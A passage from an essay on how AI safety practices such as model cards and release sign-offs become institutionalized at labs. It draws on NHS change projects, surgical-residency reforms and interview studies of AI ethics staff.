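Mahoney and Thelen developed these predictions for political institutions, and research on organizations gives little idea of how often slow erosion happens. In *Pathways of institutional change*, Micelotta, Lounsbury and Greenwood (2017) reviewed 119 empirical studies from 1990 to 2015, about 70% of them qualitative, and concluded that researchers had usually portrayed change as dramatic and overlooked small variations that might add up.

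### Four tests

Zucker's two marks and the problem of decoupling suggest four tests of whether a safety practice has stuck at a lab.

The practice should survive the departure of the people who created it, because an institution must not be tied to particular people. It should also survive a reorganization, because a practice can outlive its authors and still depend on one department's budget. The reported closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the company denies, would be such a test. Both tests use persistence as evidence, but they avoid the circularity Zucker complained about because they depend on whether the practice survived an event that would have ended a merely personal one, not on how many years it lasted.

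Once a safety practice has stuck, staff should apply it unprompted. If a lab runs its tests only after a journalist asks about them, its staff don't yet see the practice as a rule.

Finally, the practice should have required a real sacrifice from the lab at least once, such as a delayed launch, a dropped feature or an expensive safeguard. People can follow almost any rule that requires no sacrifice, so a review that has never required one may be decoupled from the decisions it is supposed to govern. One sacrifice doesn't guarantee that the lab will make another, but until it has made one, outsiders have no good reason to believe that the review can force it to.

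A practice could pass all four tests and still do no good if it measures the wrong thing, even if the measurement is thorough and expensive. Finding that out requires evidence about the tests.

### Model cards at Google

Model cards are a good case for these tests because they started with a small group inside a large company and now have an eight-year history. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed them and was presented at a conference in January 2019. Eight of the nine authors had Google addresses.

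The paper is a clear piece of theorization. It criticized developers for releasing machine learning models with very little information about how well they worked and for whom. Makers of electronic parts supplied datasheets with test results, but AI developers had no similar standard, so systematic errors came to light only after people had started using a model. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her colleagues went on to show that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women.

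Mitchell and her co-authors proposed releasing each model with a document of one or two pages. It would state what the model was for, what it was not for, and how it performed for different groups, such as people of different ages or skin types, and for combinations of those groups. They wrote two examples, for models that detect smiles in photographs and toxic comments.

The paper proposed model cards that carried very little authority. Organizations could adapt the sections and keep their training methods secret. The paper lists people who might use a card, including software developers, policymakers and people affected by the model, but it gives nobody the power to stop a release because of what the card says. The card would describe a model that someone had already decided to release. It was therefore not a divergent change in Battilana's sense.

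Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, the first and last authors, co-led Google's AI ethics research team. Both had left the company by the end of February 2021. Kahn (2021) gives both sides' accounts in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. Gebru said Google fired her after she questioned its treatment of Black employees, during a dispute over a research paper on AI ethics. Google insisted she had resigned. Three months later it fired Mitchell, who had used software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential documents and colleagues' private data. A few days before firing Mitchell, Google put several AI ethics teams under one executive, Marian Croak.

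Model cards thus survived a departure and a reorganization within about three months. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists more than fifty, from the first Gemini model to one dated 5 November 2026, including cards for music, video and robotics models. In Kahn's account, though, neither dispute was about model cards. Their survival shows that Google could keep producing them without Mitchell and Gebru, but not whether they would have lasted under an executive who wanted to get rid of them.

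### From model cards to system cards

By 2024 model cards had spread far beyond Google. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, which gave developers their own reason to write them. It also listed a tool for writing cards, a guidebook, and lessons from Kaggle and Code.org. A student can learn about model cards from these lessons without having heard of the people who invented them. Tolbert and Zucker regard such transmission to newcomers as both a cause and a consequence of institutionalization.

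Governments took up the idea too. In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on major public models more powerful than the best existing ones. They made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California now has a law on safety documents.

Meanwhile, the labs began using the card for a new purpose. A frontier lab's system card is much longer than the two pages Mitchell and her colleagues had in mind, and much of it is about catastrophic risk. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's system card for those two models, including sections on use inside the company, biological threats, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself, and resistance to jailbreaks. Mowshowitz skips much of the card because he finds it unsurprising, though he thinks it has to be there in case something goes wrong.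 Writing the cards has also become routine. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it issued the documentation as an *Update to GPT-5 System Card* because the model's safety measures were largely the same as before.

The original purpose has survived in places. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, along with a model card that gave results by estimated age, race and sex. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5% to 90.3% for other groups. Margaret Mitchell co-wrote the article, so she was still promoting the practice more than five years after Google dismissed her. The article calls model cards "a standard tool" in AI generally, but says that other developers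 of child safety classifiers don't publish them. The practice therefore hasn't reached Tolbert and Zucker's last stage, which would require everyone it was meant for to adopt it.

### Late and missing reports

Google and OpenAI both did badly in 2025 on the third test, whether staff apply the practice unprompted. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and called it its most capable model yet, but published no model card with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that a spokesperson said on 2 April that the documents were "forthcoming". Google published the card on 16 April, about three weeks after the model. Nolan and Kahn add that OpenAI had published the card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the product.

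Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it "meager" and said it lacked key safety results. He thought Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have adopted a policy of holding back the results until every user had access. Google denied going back on its commitments. In August, British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust over the report's delay. Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it was meeting its public commitments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

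These episodes look like conversion and drift. Google's looks like conversion. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report "once per model family", after the models became generally available, though the public could already use the preview. If a preview doesn't count as a release, a promise to report on every major release covers less without any change in its wording. OpenAI's decision to publish no safety report for GPT-4.1 looks like drift. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks, yet it also presented GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had received a safety evaluation. If only the leading models need a report, increasingly capable models can go without one as the leaders improve.

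The events of 2025 can also be read more favourably. Journalists, researchers and legislators all treated the missing card as a breach, which they would not have done unless they expected one. Google promised to provide it and did not argue that it had no obligation to do so. The practice therefore already had much of the rule-like quality Zucker describes outside the labs, but it was weaker inside them, because each of these launches went ahead without a card, which was published later or not at all.

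By September 2026, most models came with some mixture of benchmark results, safety evaluations, system cards and technical reports, according to Campsie and colleagues. OpenAI published evaluations for GPT-5.6 and for GPT-6 Astra, which it released early that month. By then, critics were objecting to the content of system cards rather than their absence.

In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside the older *Preparedness Framework*, a case of layering. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company committed to assigning each new model to one of the new framework's risk tiers, but the system cards for its next major releases didn't mention the tiers. California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that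 OpenAI had broken this law at least three times. The group also pointed out that the older framework, which OpenAI had used for its evaluations, doesn't assess loss of control.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the older framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer one explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. The legal question is still open, but the missing tiers are a gap between published policy and practice either way. Staff kept filling in the document they were used to, which didn't reflect the newer framework.

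### What the cards have cost

That leaves the fourth test. Astra's tests did impose a real cost, since the result obliged OpenAI to add expensive safeguards, but that requirement came from the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would still have needed the safeguards if it had given up system cards and kept the framework. Without the framework, the same result could have appeared in the system card without obliging anyone to act.

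The child safety classifier is a clearer case because the card itself revealed the problem. OpenAI disclosed the lower detection rate for images tagged as Black but still released the classifier. That may have been right, since an uneven detector may protect more children than no detector. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with making the gap visible and expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. They also cite research linking greater transparency to less racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. A card can put pressure on a developer to improve the next model, and staff who know that a bad result will become public may fix the problem before launch. Outsiders would rarely hear about such fixes, so the cards may have had more influence than anyone can document.

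Model cards lasted as documents, but they never had power over releases. That probably helped them last, because no product manager had to give up a decision when Google adopted them, and weak opposition is one of Tolbert and Zucker's conditions. The eight's test reports could spread in the same way. Their sign-off, however, requires a product manager to give up some control over releases, and a lab could keep publishing the reports long after the officer had lost the power to refuse a release.

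## Position, networks and allies: evidence from hospitals

The best evidence on who can make a change like the sign-off from inside an organization comes from hospitals. Doctors have long controlled most decisions there, and researchers have followed nurses and junior doctors who tried to change that.

### Sixty-eight projects in the NHS

Battilana and Casciaro tracked 68 change projects in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) for a year from 2004. The service employed more than a million people in over 600 organizations. By convention, doctors had authority over nurses and other health professionals, and hospitals dominated the primary care organizations that treated people closer to home. The government had been trying to loosen both conventions since 1997, but they were still firmly in place.

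The projects were led by clinical managers, who have both clinical and managerial duties. They were taking a two-week business school course that required each of them to start a change in their own organization. All 95 applicants got a place, and the study covers the 68 who answered a survey about their contacts. A quarter of them were doctors, and the rest were nurses or other professionals such as physiotherapists.

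Two raters who did not know the hypotheses read a description of each project and scored how far the project diverged from the two conventions. Nurse-led discharge scored high. A plan for nurses to perform ultrasound examinations scored in the middle, because it gave them a new task but no new decision-making power. Hiring an assistant to run a computerized booking system scored low.

After twelve months, each manager rated how far the change had become standard practice, on a scale from one to five. To check for exaggeration, the researchers interviewed two colleagues of each manager, and independent raters working from the interview notes gave almost the same scores. The average was 3.91, so most projects had got a long way. But the managers had volunteered for training in how to change organizations, so their success rate is a poor guide to how an ordinary employee would do, and it is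 more useful to compare them with one another.

### Burt's constraint

Battilana and Casciaro asked whether a manager does better with contacts who all know one another or contacts who don't. Network researchers call the gap between two unconnected people a structural hole, and someone who knows both can act as a go-between. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), the sociologist Ronald Burt argued that go-betweens see more ways of thinking and behaving, and so have more options to choose from and combine.

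Burt's measure of a person's network is called constraint. It is high when a person depends on a few contacts, or on contacts who are closely tied to one another. The documentation for igraph, a software package for studying networks, defines it like this:

Cᵢ = Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ + Σₖ pᵢₖ pₖⱼ)²

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of person i's time and effort that goes to contact j. The second term adds the indirect ties, which run from i to j through another contact k.

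Suppose one of the eight, a tester, divides her time equally among four people. If none of them know one another, each has a direct share of 1/4 and there are no indirect ties, so the squared shares add up to 4 × 1/16 = 0.25.

Now suppose that all four know one another equally well. Each of them divides their time among four people too, the tester and the other three contacts. For each contact, the indirect ties come to 3 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 3/16. Adding the direct share of 1/4 gives 7/16. The square of 7/16 is about 0.19, and the sum over all four contacts is about 0.77.

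A network can score high on constraint even if many of the people in it have never met. If one of the tester's four contacts is her manager, who knows the other three, and they don't know one another, her score is about 0.68. She can hardly approach anyone without her manager hearing about it. Centrality Zoo's *Burt's constraint* explains that constraint also rises when contacts share information through one central person.

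### Which network suits which change

Battilana and Casciaro found that, on average, constraint made no detectable difference to whether a change was adopted. Its effect depended on how divergent the change was. Managers whose contacts didn't know one another did better with divergent changes and worse with modest ones.

This is a statistical interaction, with a coefficient of −5.83 and a standard error of 2.04. A rise of one standard deviation (0.12) in the manager's constraint went with a fall of about 0.23 points in adoption for a project one standard deviation more divergent than average, and a gain of about 0.30 points for a project one standard deviation less divergent than average. These effects are moderate, since the standard deviation of adoption was 0.82 points. The margin of error is wide enough that the data are compatible with an interaction less than a third as strong.

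Two nurses who tried to introduce nurse-led discharge in different hospitals show how the advantage works. One had good contacts among managers, nurses and doctors. She went to the managers first and told them the change would cut waiting times, a government target. Then she told the nurses it would give them more say in the hospital. She approached the doctors last because she expected them to refuse, and told them they would have less routine work and more time for complex cases.

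The other nurse got on well with her fellow nurses but didn't know all the doctors or the administrators. One doctor told the hospital's chief executive that he would not take part, and complained that the nurse didn't know how people worked there. She later thought she should have spent more time getting to know the senior doctors before she began.

A close-knit network worked better for introducing the booking system, which threatened nobody's authority. In one primary care organization, a receptionist said that everyone knew and trusted the person introducing it, and staff accepted it. In another, the manager had scattered contacts and ran into difficulties, and a receptionist said she hardly knew the manager.

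Battilana and Casciaro add that a go-between can present a change differently to each group with little risk that the groups will compare what they heard. The eight shouldn't rely on the groups staying apart. They can tell a product manager that the sign-off will prevent last-minute surprises and a lawyer that it will leave a clear record. But if they describe a test result more mildly to the product manager than to the officer, they will lose the trust of both as soon as the two talk.

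A manager's rank made no detectable difference to adoption, which is good news for a junior team. Managers whom colleagues asked for advice had more success. The survey counted the people who regularly came to a manager for advice and subtracted those the manager went to. Each additional person in this net count was associated with about a third of a point more adoption, whether or not the change was divergent. This may partly reflect ability, since people tend to consult colleagues who get things done. Still, it suggests that the eight should spend some of their time answering other teams' questions before they ask for a veto.

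A more recent critique, *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning*, argues that constraint is a poor measure of structural holes and mostly captures simpler features of a person's individual ties. For example, if none of a person's contacts know each other, the person scores 0.5 with two contacts and 0.1 with ten. So some of the managers who succeeded with divergent changes may simply have known more people. Battilana and Casciaro also tried two other measures of how connected a manager's contacts were, and got results that were in the same direction but less robust. The practical advice is similar either way, because a team that knows few people outside its own department is badly placed to move a decision between departments.

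### Who starts a divergent change

In *The Enabling Role of Social Position*, Battilana (2011) used 93 NHS projects to study who starts divergent changes. She found that whether people did so depended on their position in both the health service and their own organization. People who tried to shift work or authority between organizations also tended to have a different profile from those who tried to shift it between professions.

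In the later study of 68 projects, managers in primary care organizations, which had less status than hospitals, started more divergent changes, as did managers with more years in management. The finding on status fits the idea, from the debate on embedded agency, that people at the edge of a field have more to gain from change. Some of the effect may be self-interest, since a primary care organization gains staff and money when a service moves out of a hospital. But primary care managers were about as likely as the others to get their changes adopted, so their weak position in the field did not obviously hinder them.

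For the eight, the sign-off would shift authority between groups inside the lab, while giving the tests to an outside evaluator would shift it between organizations. If Battilana's finding also applies here, the person most likely to push for the sign-off may not be the one most likely to push for outside testing.

### Two hospitals and the 80-hour week

For *Operating Room*, Kellogg (2009) spent 15 months observing surgical residents, doctors in training, at two American teaching hospitals, which she calls Advent and Bayshore. Her observations can show what people did from week to week, which scores taken after a year can't. Residents had been working 100 to 120 hours a week, and the body that accredits their training ordered hospitals to cut this to 80 from July 2003. Both hospitals started a year early.

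Each hospital set up a "night float" team of residents who worked overnight. First-year residents, called interns, could then go home at about seven in the evening instead of nine, but only if they handed their unfinished work to the night team. This meant asking residents senior to the interns to do paperwork and routine checks. Many of them felt they had already done their share of this work as interns. Many surgeons also believed that a patient was safest when one resident followed the whole case, and admired the "iron man" who never went home.

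The two hospitals had much in common. At both, the directors of surgery supported the change and found the extra staff, and Kellogg counted 12 reformers among the more senior residents at Advent and 11 at Bayshore. When interns at either hospital tried handing work over, opponents punished them by gossiping about them to the surgeons, some of whom then put less effort into teaching them. Reformers at both complained to one another over lunch, gained confidence and got the directors to repeat the rule. Night staff who opposed the change then "forgot" the tasks they were given, and patients sometimes weren't ready for their operations.

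Before the change, Kellogg found no handovers of routine work at either hospital. Once practice had settled, interns handed over routine work in 91% of the 35 shift changes she tracked at Advent and in none of the 30 she tracked at Bayshore.

Kellogg traces the difference to a daily meeting called afternoon rounds, in which the residents on a surgical team reviewed their patients. At Advent they met in a private room and had time to talk, and everyone involved in the handover usually came, including the chief resident, the intern and the night float. At Bayshore they met in a shared lounge where other residents were working. Usually only the intern and one senior colleague attended, and they talked only about patients. At both hospitals the rota sometimes produced a team of all reformers, but only at Advent could such a team work out the new system together.

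The way the two hospitals handled patients' progress notes shows why this mattered. Interns used to arrive at four in the morning and write the notes before rounds, which was impossible if they arrived at six. At Advent, an intern raised the problem and the night float offered to write the notes. He wouldn't have time on busy nights, so the chief agreed that the intern could finish them later in the day. At Bayshore, a night float made the same offer to an intern in private, and one night she was too busy to write the notes. The intern blamed himself, and the chief, who had not been part of the arrangement, blamed him too.

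Kellogg calls meetings like Advent's "relational spaces". They are isolated from opponents of the change, they allow people to talk about more than the task in hand, and they include someone from every role the change affects. She recorded 31 such meetings. Residents jointly identified problems with the new way of working in 61% of them and negotiated solutions in 55%. She saw neither in any of the 149 lunch-table and call-room meetings she recorded at the two hospitals. Reformers could speak freely in those meetings, but the whole team was never present.

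Other evidence from Advent suggests that isolation mattered too. Rounds on its mixed teams included every role, but an opponent was present, and Kellogg did not see reformers attempt the change there. That also counts against the idea that Advent simply had a more open culture. Reformers also didn't choose whom they worked with, because the rota assigned residents to teams at random before the programme began. But Kellogg compared only two hospitals, and she acknowledges that Advent's reformers may have had better social skills, or relationships that she couldn't see.

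Advent's opponents gave way gradually. Missed tasks were disrupting operations, and the reformers could point to teams where handovers had worked. After ten and a half months, the surgeons agreed to put an intern on the night team to replace the seniors who had been taking turns on it, and who had resisted most. Bayshore's reformers proposed the same solution, but they had stopped attempting handovers, so the surgeons were under no pressure to accept it. Advent's solution was also a compromise, because fewer seniors had to do interns' work. The eight might look for a similar compromise, such as a sign-off that gives product managers less paperwork but still lets the officer refuse.

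### How opponents split an alliance

Reform can fail even when its supporters are united. In *Making the Cut*, Kellogg (2012) compared Advent with a third hospital, Calhoun, where reformers also met apart from their opponents and organized across ranks. Reformers made up 13 of the 16 chief residents and interns she interviewed at Calhoun and 10 of 14 at Advent. Yet over the year, the share who consistently followed the new practices fell from 81% to 19% at Calhoun, while it rose from 71% to 100% at Advent. Calhoun's residents also falsified the time sheets they sent to the accrediting body, so the hospital appeared to comply.

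Opponents at both hospitals targeted the men who supported the change. They called it weak and girlish to hand over work, excluded men who did so from trips to the gym, and gave interesting operations to those who ignored the new rules. At Calhoun, this pressure led the male chiefs to abandon the reform, and the male interns followed. Female interns used the new practices only under female chiefs, who were the only people still committed to the reform at the end of the year.

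Kellogg's explanation is that men at Calhoun already felt their status slipping. Three of the eight chief residents there were women, an unusually high number, compared with one of seven at Advent. Women at Calhoun also behaved more like the high-status men, even wearing the same surgical caps. All seven male reformers she interviewed at Calhoun worried about seeming feminine, while none of the six at Advent did. The Calhoun chief who had been the most vocal male supporter of the reform changed his vote for a teaching award so that, as he put it, "the women wouldn't win".

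The explanation is plausible, but it rests on 30 people and on interviews at the start and end of the year. As Kellogg notes, such interviews can't establish how often opponents used these tactics, and opponents at Calhoun may have used them more. The accrediting body was also due to inspect Advent that year, but not Calhoun until several years later. Kellogg thinks this can't explain the result, because the rule was already in force when Calhoun began its programme. But a hospital may still worry more about a rule if the inspection is months away rather than years.

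Kellogg expects the tactic to work elsewhere if a reform changes what counts as good performance and people already associate the new behaviour with a lower-status group. Both could be true at a lab where engineers earn respect by releasing capable models quickly and see checks and signatures as the compliance department's work. An opponent of the sign-off could tell an engineer who supported it that she had become a bureaucrat, without having to argue that the tests were useless.

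Her account also implies that such mockery should work best at a lab where safety staff have begun to compete with engineers for senior posts and computing power, because the engineers there already have reason to worry about their standing. A safety team might therefore find it harder to keep its engineering allies as its influence grows. Nobody has tested this prediction at a lab. If it is right, the eight need several respected engineers on their side, because one can be isolated. At Advent, male interns who supported the change could still belong to a group of men, led by chiefs who also supported it.

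### Whom the eight should bring together

Kellogg's findings suggest that the eight should begin with a small group that covers every role in the sign-off. At a typical lab it would include:

- a researcher who trains the model and can say when a version is ready to test, and when it has changed since
- a tester from the safety team
- the product manager who sets the launch date
- the officer who signs, and a deputy for when the officer is away
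- the engineer who makes the model available to users and would have to check for the signature first

These people would work through a real release together and settle the problems that no policy covers. Suppose the researcher fixes a bug two days after the tests finish. The tester can't decide alone whether the old results still count, because repeating the tests might move the launch date. If the researcher and the tester settle this privately, the officer may later blame one of them for a gap that nobody had discussed with her, much as Bayshore's chief blamed the intern.

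Everyone in the group should want the sign-off to work, at least at first. A group without opponents may not hear about its mistakes, but working on a real release should reveal some of them. The eight can invite critics once they have a version that works.

To recruit such a group, the eight need contacts outside their own team. A tester who divided her time equally among her seven teammates, all of whom knew one another, would have a constraint of about 0.49, well above the average of 0.34 among the NHS managers. If she divided her time equally among three teammates and four people in separate departments who didn't know one another, her constraint would be about 0.25. She would still have seven contacts, but she could approach product, research, legal and engineering staff one at a time.

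Battilana and Casciaro's result also suggests that the eight should divide the work. The capability tests don't change who has authority, so the best person to introduce them is someone whose colleagues all know and trust one another. The sign-off needs someone with separate contacts in each department. Their study measured one manager's network per project, so it can't show whether two people with different networks do better than one, but a team of eight can easily try using two.

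A go-between, who keeps contacts apart, and a relational space, which brings them together, may be useful at different stages. The nurse who succeeded with nurse-led discharge won over each group separately, and a tester could do the same before introducing her allies to one another. The introductions matter for the sign-off's survival because if the product manager and the officer know each other only through the tester, their cooperation may end when she leaves.

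Neither body of research tests survival of that kind. Battilana and Casciaro measured adoption after a year and did not study what happened once the managers who started the changes moved on. Residents at Advent changed teams every month or two, so the new practice didn't depend on any one team. But Kellogg stopped observing in June 2003, just before a new class of interns was due to arrive.

Advent's reformers also had two advantages that the eight may lack. An outside body had already ordered the change, and the directors risked their accreditation if they ignored it. The order gave reformers a rule to cite and superiors who had to listen, but it wasn't enough by itself, since interns kept within the 80-hour limit at only a third of American general surgery programmes in the first year. The interns also stood to gain personally, because they could go home earlier. A release review mostly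 protects people who don't work at the lab, and it burdens colleagues who want to launch on time. Until an executive or a regulator requires the sign-off, the eight will have to ask those colleagues for it as a favour.

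## Persuading product teams: evidence from AI ethics staff

Technology companies began to hire AI ethics staff in the late 2010s, and a large part of the job was asking for favours. Like the eight, these staff had no product of their own. They looked for problems such as racial bias in a ranking system or toxic answers from a chatbot, and tried to get product teams to fix them.

Two studies treat AI ethics staff as institutional entrepreneurs. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current and former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. Five of the companies mainly served other businesses and three ran social media platforms.

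Neither group of researchers watched a negotiation with a product team, so we mostly have one side's account. Ali and colleagues' sample may also be skewed, since many of the more than 150 people they contacted declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

### Launches, metrics and reorganizations

Product staff were usually friendly and told the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed that they wanted to help. They resisted mainly when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Ethics staff often saw a model only after its developers had trained it, when even a small correction could require rushed work.

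One director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He argued that small teams couldn't keep auditing every product, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticized the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some ethics teams were unknown to the people they most needed to persuade.

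Metrics were the second barrier. Product teams had numerical targets, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had to show that their proposals would help meet those targets or at least not hurt them. An intern at one company had to prove that leaving its product alone would lose more money than slowing it down to prevent harm, but he never saw evidence that strong. When ethics staff gave engineers a tool for comparing a model's performance across groups of people, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could tell them. The eight should have an easier time here, because a safety framework can specify which test result requires action.

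The third barrier was constant reorganization. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects the team had already tried. Ethics staff depended on personal relationships with product teams, so a reorganization could undo months of work. A release review that depended on such relationships would probably not survive a reorganization.

These barriers made it risky for individuals to raise concerns. One interviewee, called Sam in the study, said that pushing loudly for "more brakes" was risky because "it was not built into the process". Another, Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem around a launch and would have had no protection if he reported it. Several people said the pressure was worse for colleagues from marginalized groups.

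Sam's remark is a good argument for the sign-off, which makes refusing a launch part of the officer's job, whereas a tester has to step outside her role to object. The officer's boss could still remove her for refusing too often.

### Finding the right words

Theorization, the work of naming a failing and justifying a remedy, can appeal to moral or pragmatic legitimacy. According to *Theorizing Change*, a practice gains moral legitimacy when people see that it fits norms they already accept, and pragmatic legitimacy when they believe it works better than the alternative. The eight could make a moral case by saying that the lab has promised to test its models and keeps that promise through the sign-off. They could make a pragmatic case by saying that an early review finds problems two weeks before a launch instead of two hours before.

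AI ethics staff mostly made the pragmatic case. Kate, who had worked at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team because the words were loaded. Instead, she said she had come to help the team make a better product.

Ahlawat and colleagues heard the same argument from people who used it as a tactic and from people who believed it. Some of the believers equated ethical AI with accuracy, or with giving every user a consistent experience. They may have thought so before they took the job, but people who spend years describing a practice in someone else's terms may also come to judge it in those terms. A safety team that always presented its tests as a way to avoid delays could likewise come to judge the tests by whether they prevent delays.

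Choosing the right words is part of social skill, which Fligstein (2001) defines in *Social Skill and the Theory of Fields* as the ability to get other people to cooperate. Socially skilled people work out what others believe is in their interest, then describe a plan to fit. They may settle the agenda before a meeting, or act as a go-between who seems to want nothing personally. They may ask for more than they expect to get, or let other people believe they thought of the idea themselves.

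Before presenting results to a product team at his company, Dave found out whether one member had unusual influence, and asked people who knew the team who needed to be in the room. Ayesha, another interviewee, had to message engineers often enough to get their help but not so often that she annoyed them.

Social skill is a useful description but a weak explanation. If we call Dave skilled because people cooperated with him, we can't use his skill to explain why they cooperated. Fligstein offers the idea as a set of concepts for studying people's actions, not as a theory with testable predictions. He also thinks skill may matter little when the rules and resources strongly favour the most powerful group. A tester facing a product manager with a launch date is in roughly that situation.

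His account also contains a danger for the eight. Socially skilled people, he writes, keep their goals fairly open and take what the system will give them. This is sensible when the eight are choosing which product to start with, but if they apply it to everything, they may give up the officer's power to refuse in return for a bigger testing budget. Before negotiating, they should decide which parts of the proposal they can give up.

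### From an optional review to a required one

In 2019, a required review before release was still mostly something that ethics staff hoped for. Late that year, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Eleven did responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Asked about an ideal future, most imagined that their companies would require a review before releasing new features.

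By 2023, some companies had compulsory reviews. Several people told Ahlawat and colleagues about release procedures with multiple checkpoints and named reviewers who had to approve each stage. The two studies recruited different people, so they can't show how much any one company changed, but the later interviews explain how a review can become compulsory.

Ethics staff began by building relationships. They ran workshops, presented earlier work and looked for product teams willing to let them in. The willing teams often had a member with a personal interest in ethics or fairness, as well as time to answer questions. This took a lot of effort, and the choice of product depended partly on which teams happened to be friendly.

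Staff then ran a pilot, building a measurement or tool for one product and checking that it was useful there before adapting it so other teams could use it without help. Some chose a popular product, so that success would affect many people and attract attention. Others started with a small one, where they could experiment quickly and a mistake would do less damage. To avoid depending on goodwill, some teams also assigned a contact person to each product or agreed on shared performance targets.

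Companies could then attach the new review to ones that product teams already expected. A product manager on an ethics team said the responsible AI review had become "just another thing" in the release process, alongside privacy, security and accessibility reviews. By attaching their review in this way, the eight don't have to invent a new stopping point. If every launch already waits for a privacy review, product managers already schedule time for reviews, and the engineer who publishes the model has a checklist the eight can add a line to.

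But a safety review can also inherit the weaknesses of the review it joins. Ahlawat and colleagues cite Ari Waldman, who argues that privacy reviews at technology companies often produce a lot of documentation but little protection for users. If a lab's privacy reviewers approve everything by email on the last afternoon, the eight shouldn't expect product managers to treat a safety officer's signature differently.

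The last step was to make the review a requirement, with support from the company's leaders. The same product manager said that when it was optional, ethics staff had to go "banging on virtual doors" to get people to do it. By the time it became compulsory, the staff had learned how to run it and the product teams had got used to it, so the leaders were not imposing an untried practice.

This path is believable, but the evidence for it is thin. Both of those descriptions come from one person, and the other steps come from people at various companies, so perhaps no single review went through all the steps in this order. The study also doesn't include a count of optional reviews that never became compulsory.

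The researchers argue that leaders' support matters more for a new organizational procedure than for a new technical tool. This conclusion is more secure because it also follows from how companies work. Two teams can agree to use a tool without asking anyone else, but only someone senior can make every team wait for approval. The eight could therefore spread their capability tests from one willing team to another, but they will need an executive to require the sign-off.

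Ethics teams still depend on people in power after the order is given. One participant warned that the teams' work could be "wiped out overnight" by those people. A lab could keep the sign-off after such a decision only if an office outside the safety team were responsible for it.

Even a mandate doesn't settle whom it covers. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a technology organization that wanted to spread responsible AI practices to all its staff. The research began as a search for better templates, checklists and audits, but found that the more pressing problem was that practitioners felt little connection to the process and resisted it. The formative study included only five formal interviews, along with informal conversations, at one organization. Still, it's easy to imagine a product manager raising the objection in the title after what she considers a minor update.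 The eight should make sure someone other than the product manager decides whether the review applies.

### Why measuring was easier than fixing

The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could say a lot about how they found and measured problems, but they often knew much less about what product teams did with the results. The researchers conclude that ethics staff had far more control over measuring problems than over mitigating them, for instance by retraining the model or removing a feature.

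Measurement is rarely much of a burden for a product team. The team may have to explain its system or give someone access, but it can keep its launch date and features. Mitigation can require the team to delay the launch or drop features. One company added a fairness metric to the platform its engineers used to compare versions of a product, so they saw the fairness score next to the business results. An ethics employee there said that including the metric was one thing, and "having people take action on it is another".

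An applied scientist described a disagreement between an ethics team and a product team over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse them. The product team saw the ability to handle these requests as an exciting selling point and refused to reduce it, though it accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. The scientist's company had clear AI ethics guidelines and an established release procedure. Yet members of the ethics team heard, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," when they joined a major launch three months before the shipping date.

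When product teams agreed to a fix, they often preferred a quick one. One company installed a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of some new products, and the list then broke other systems. Such a list can hide a model's fault from users without correcting the fault.

Many ethics staff thought product managers should have the final say. One applied scientist was frustrated when teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. This view is reasonable when the people who benefit from a model are also the ones harmed by its faults. It is less convincing for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the people at risk may never have used the model and the product manager's targets don't reflect their interests.

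If the pattern holds at a lab, product teams will welcome the eight's tests long before they accept the sign-off. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend counting how often a measurement crosses its limit and the company approves the update anyway. A lab could keep the same count for models, and its board would learn more from it than from the number of tests completed.

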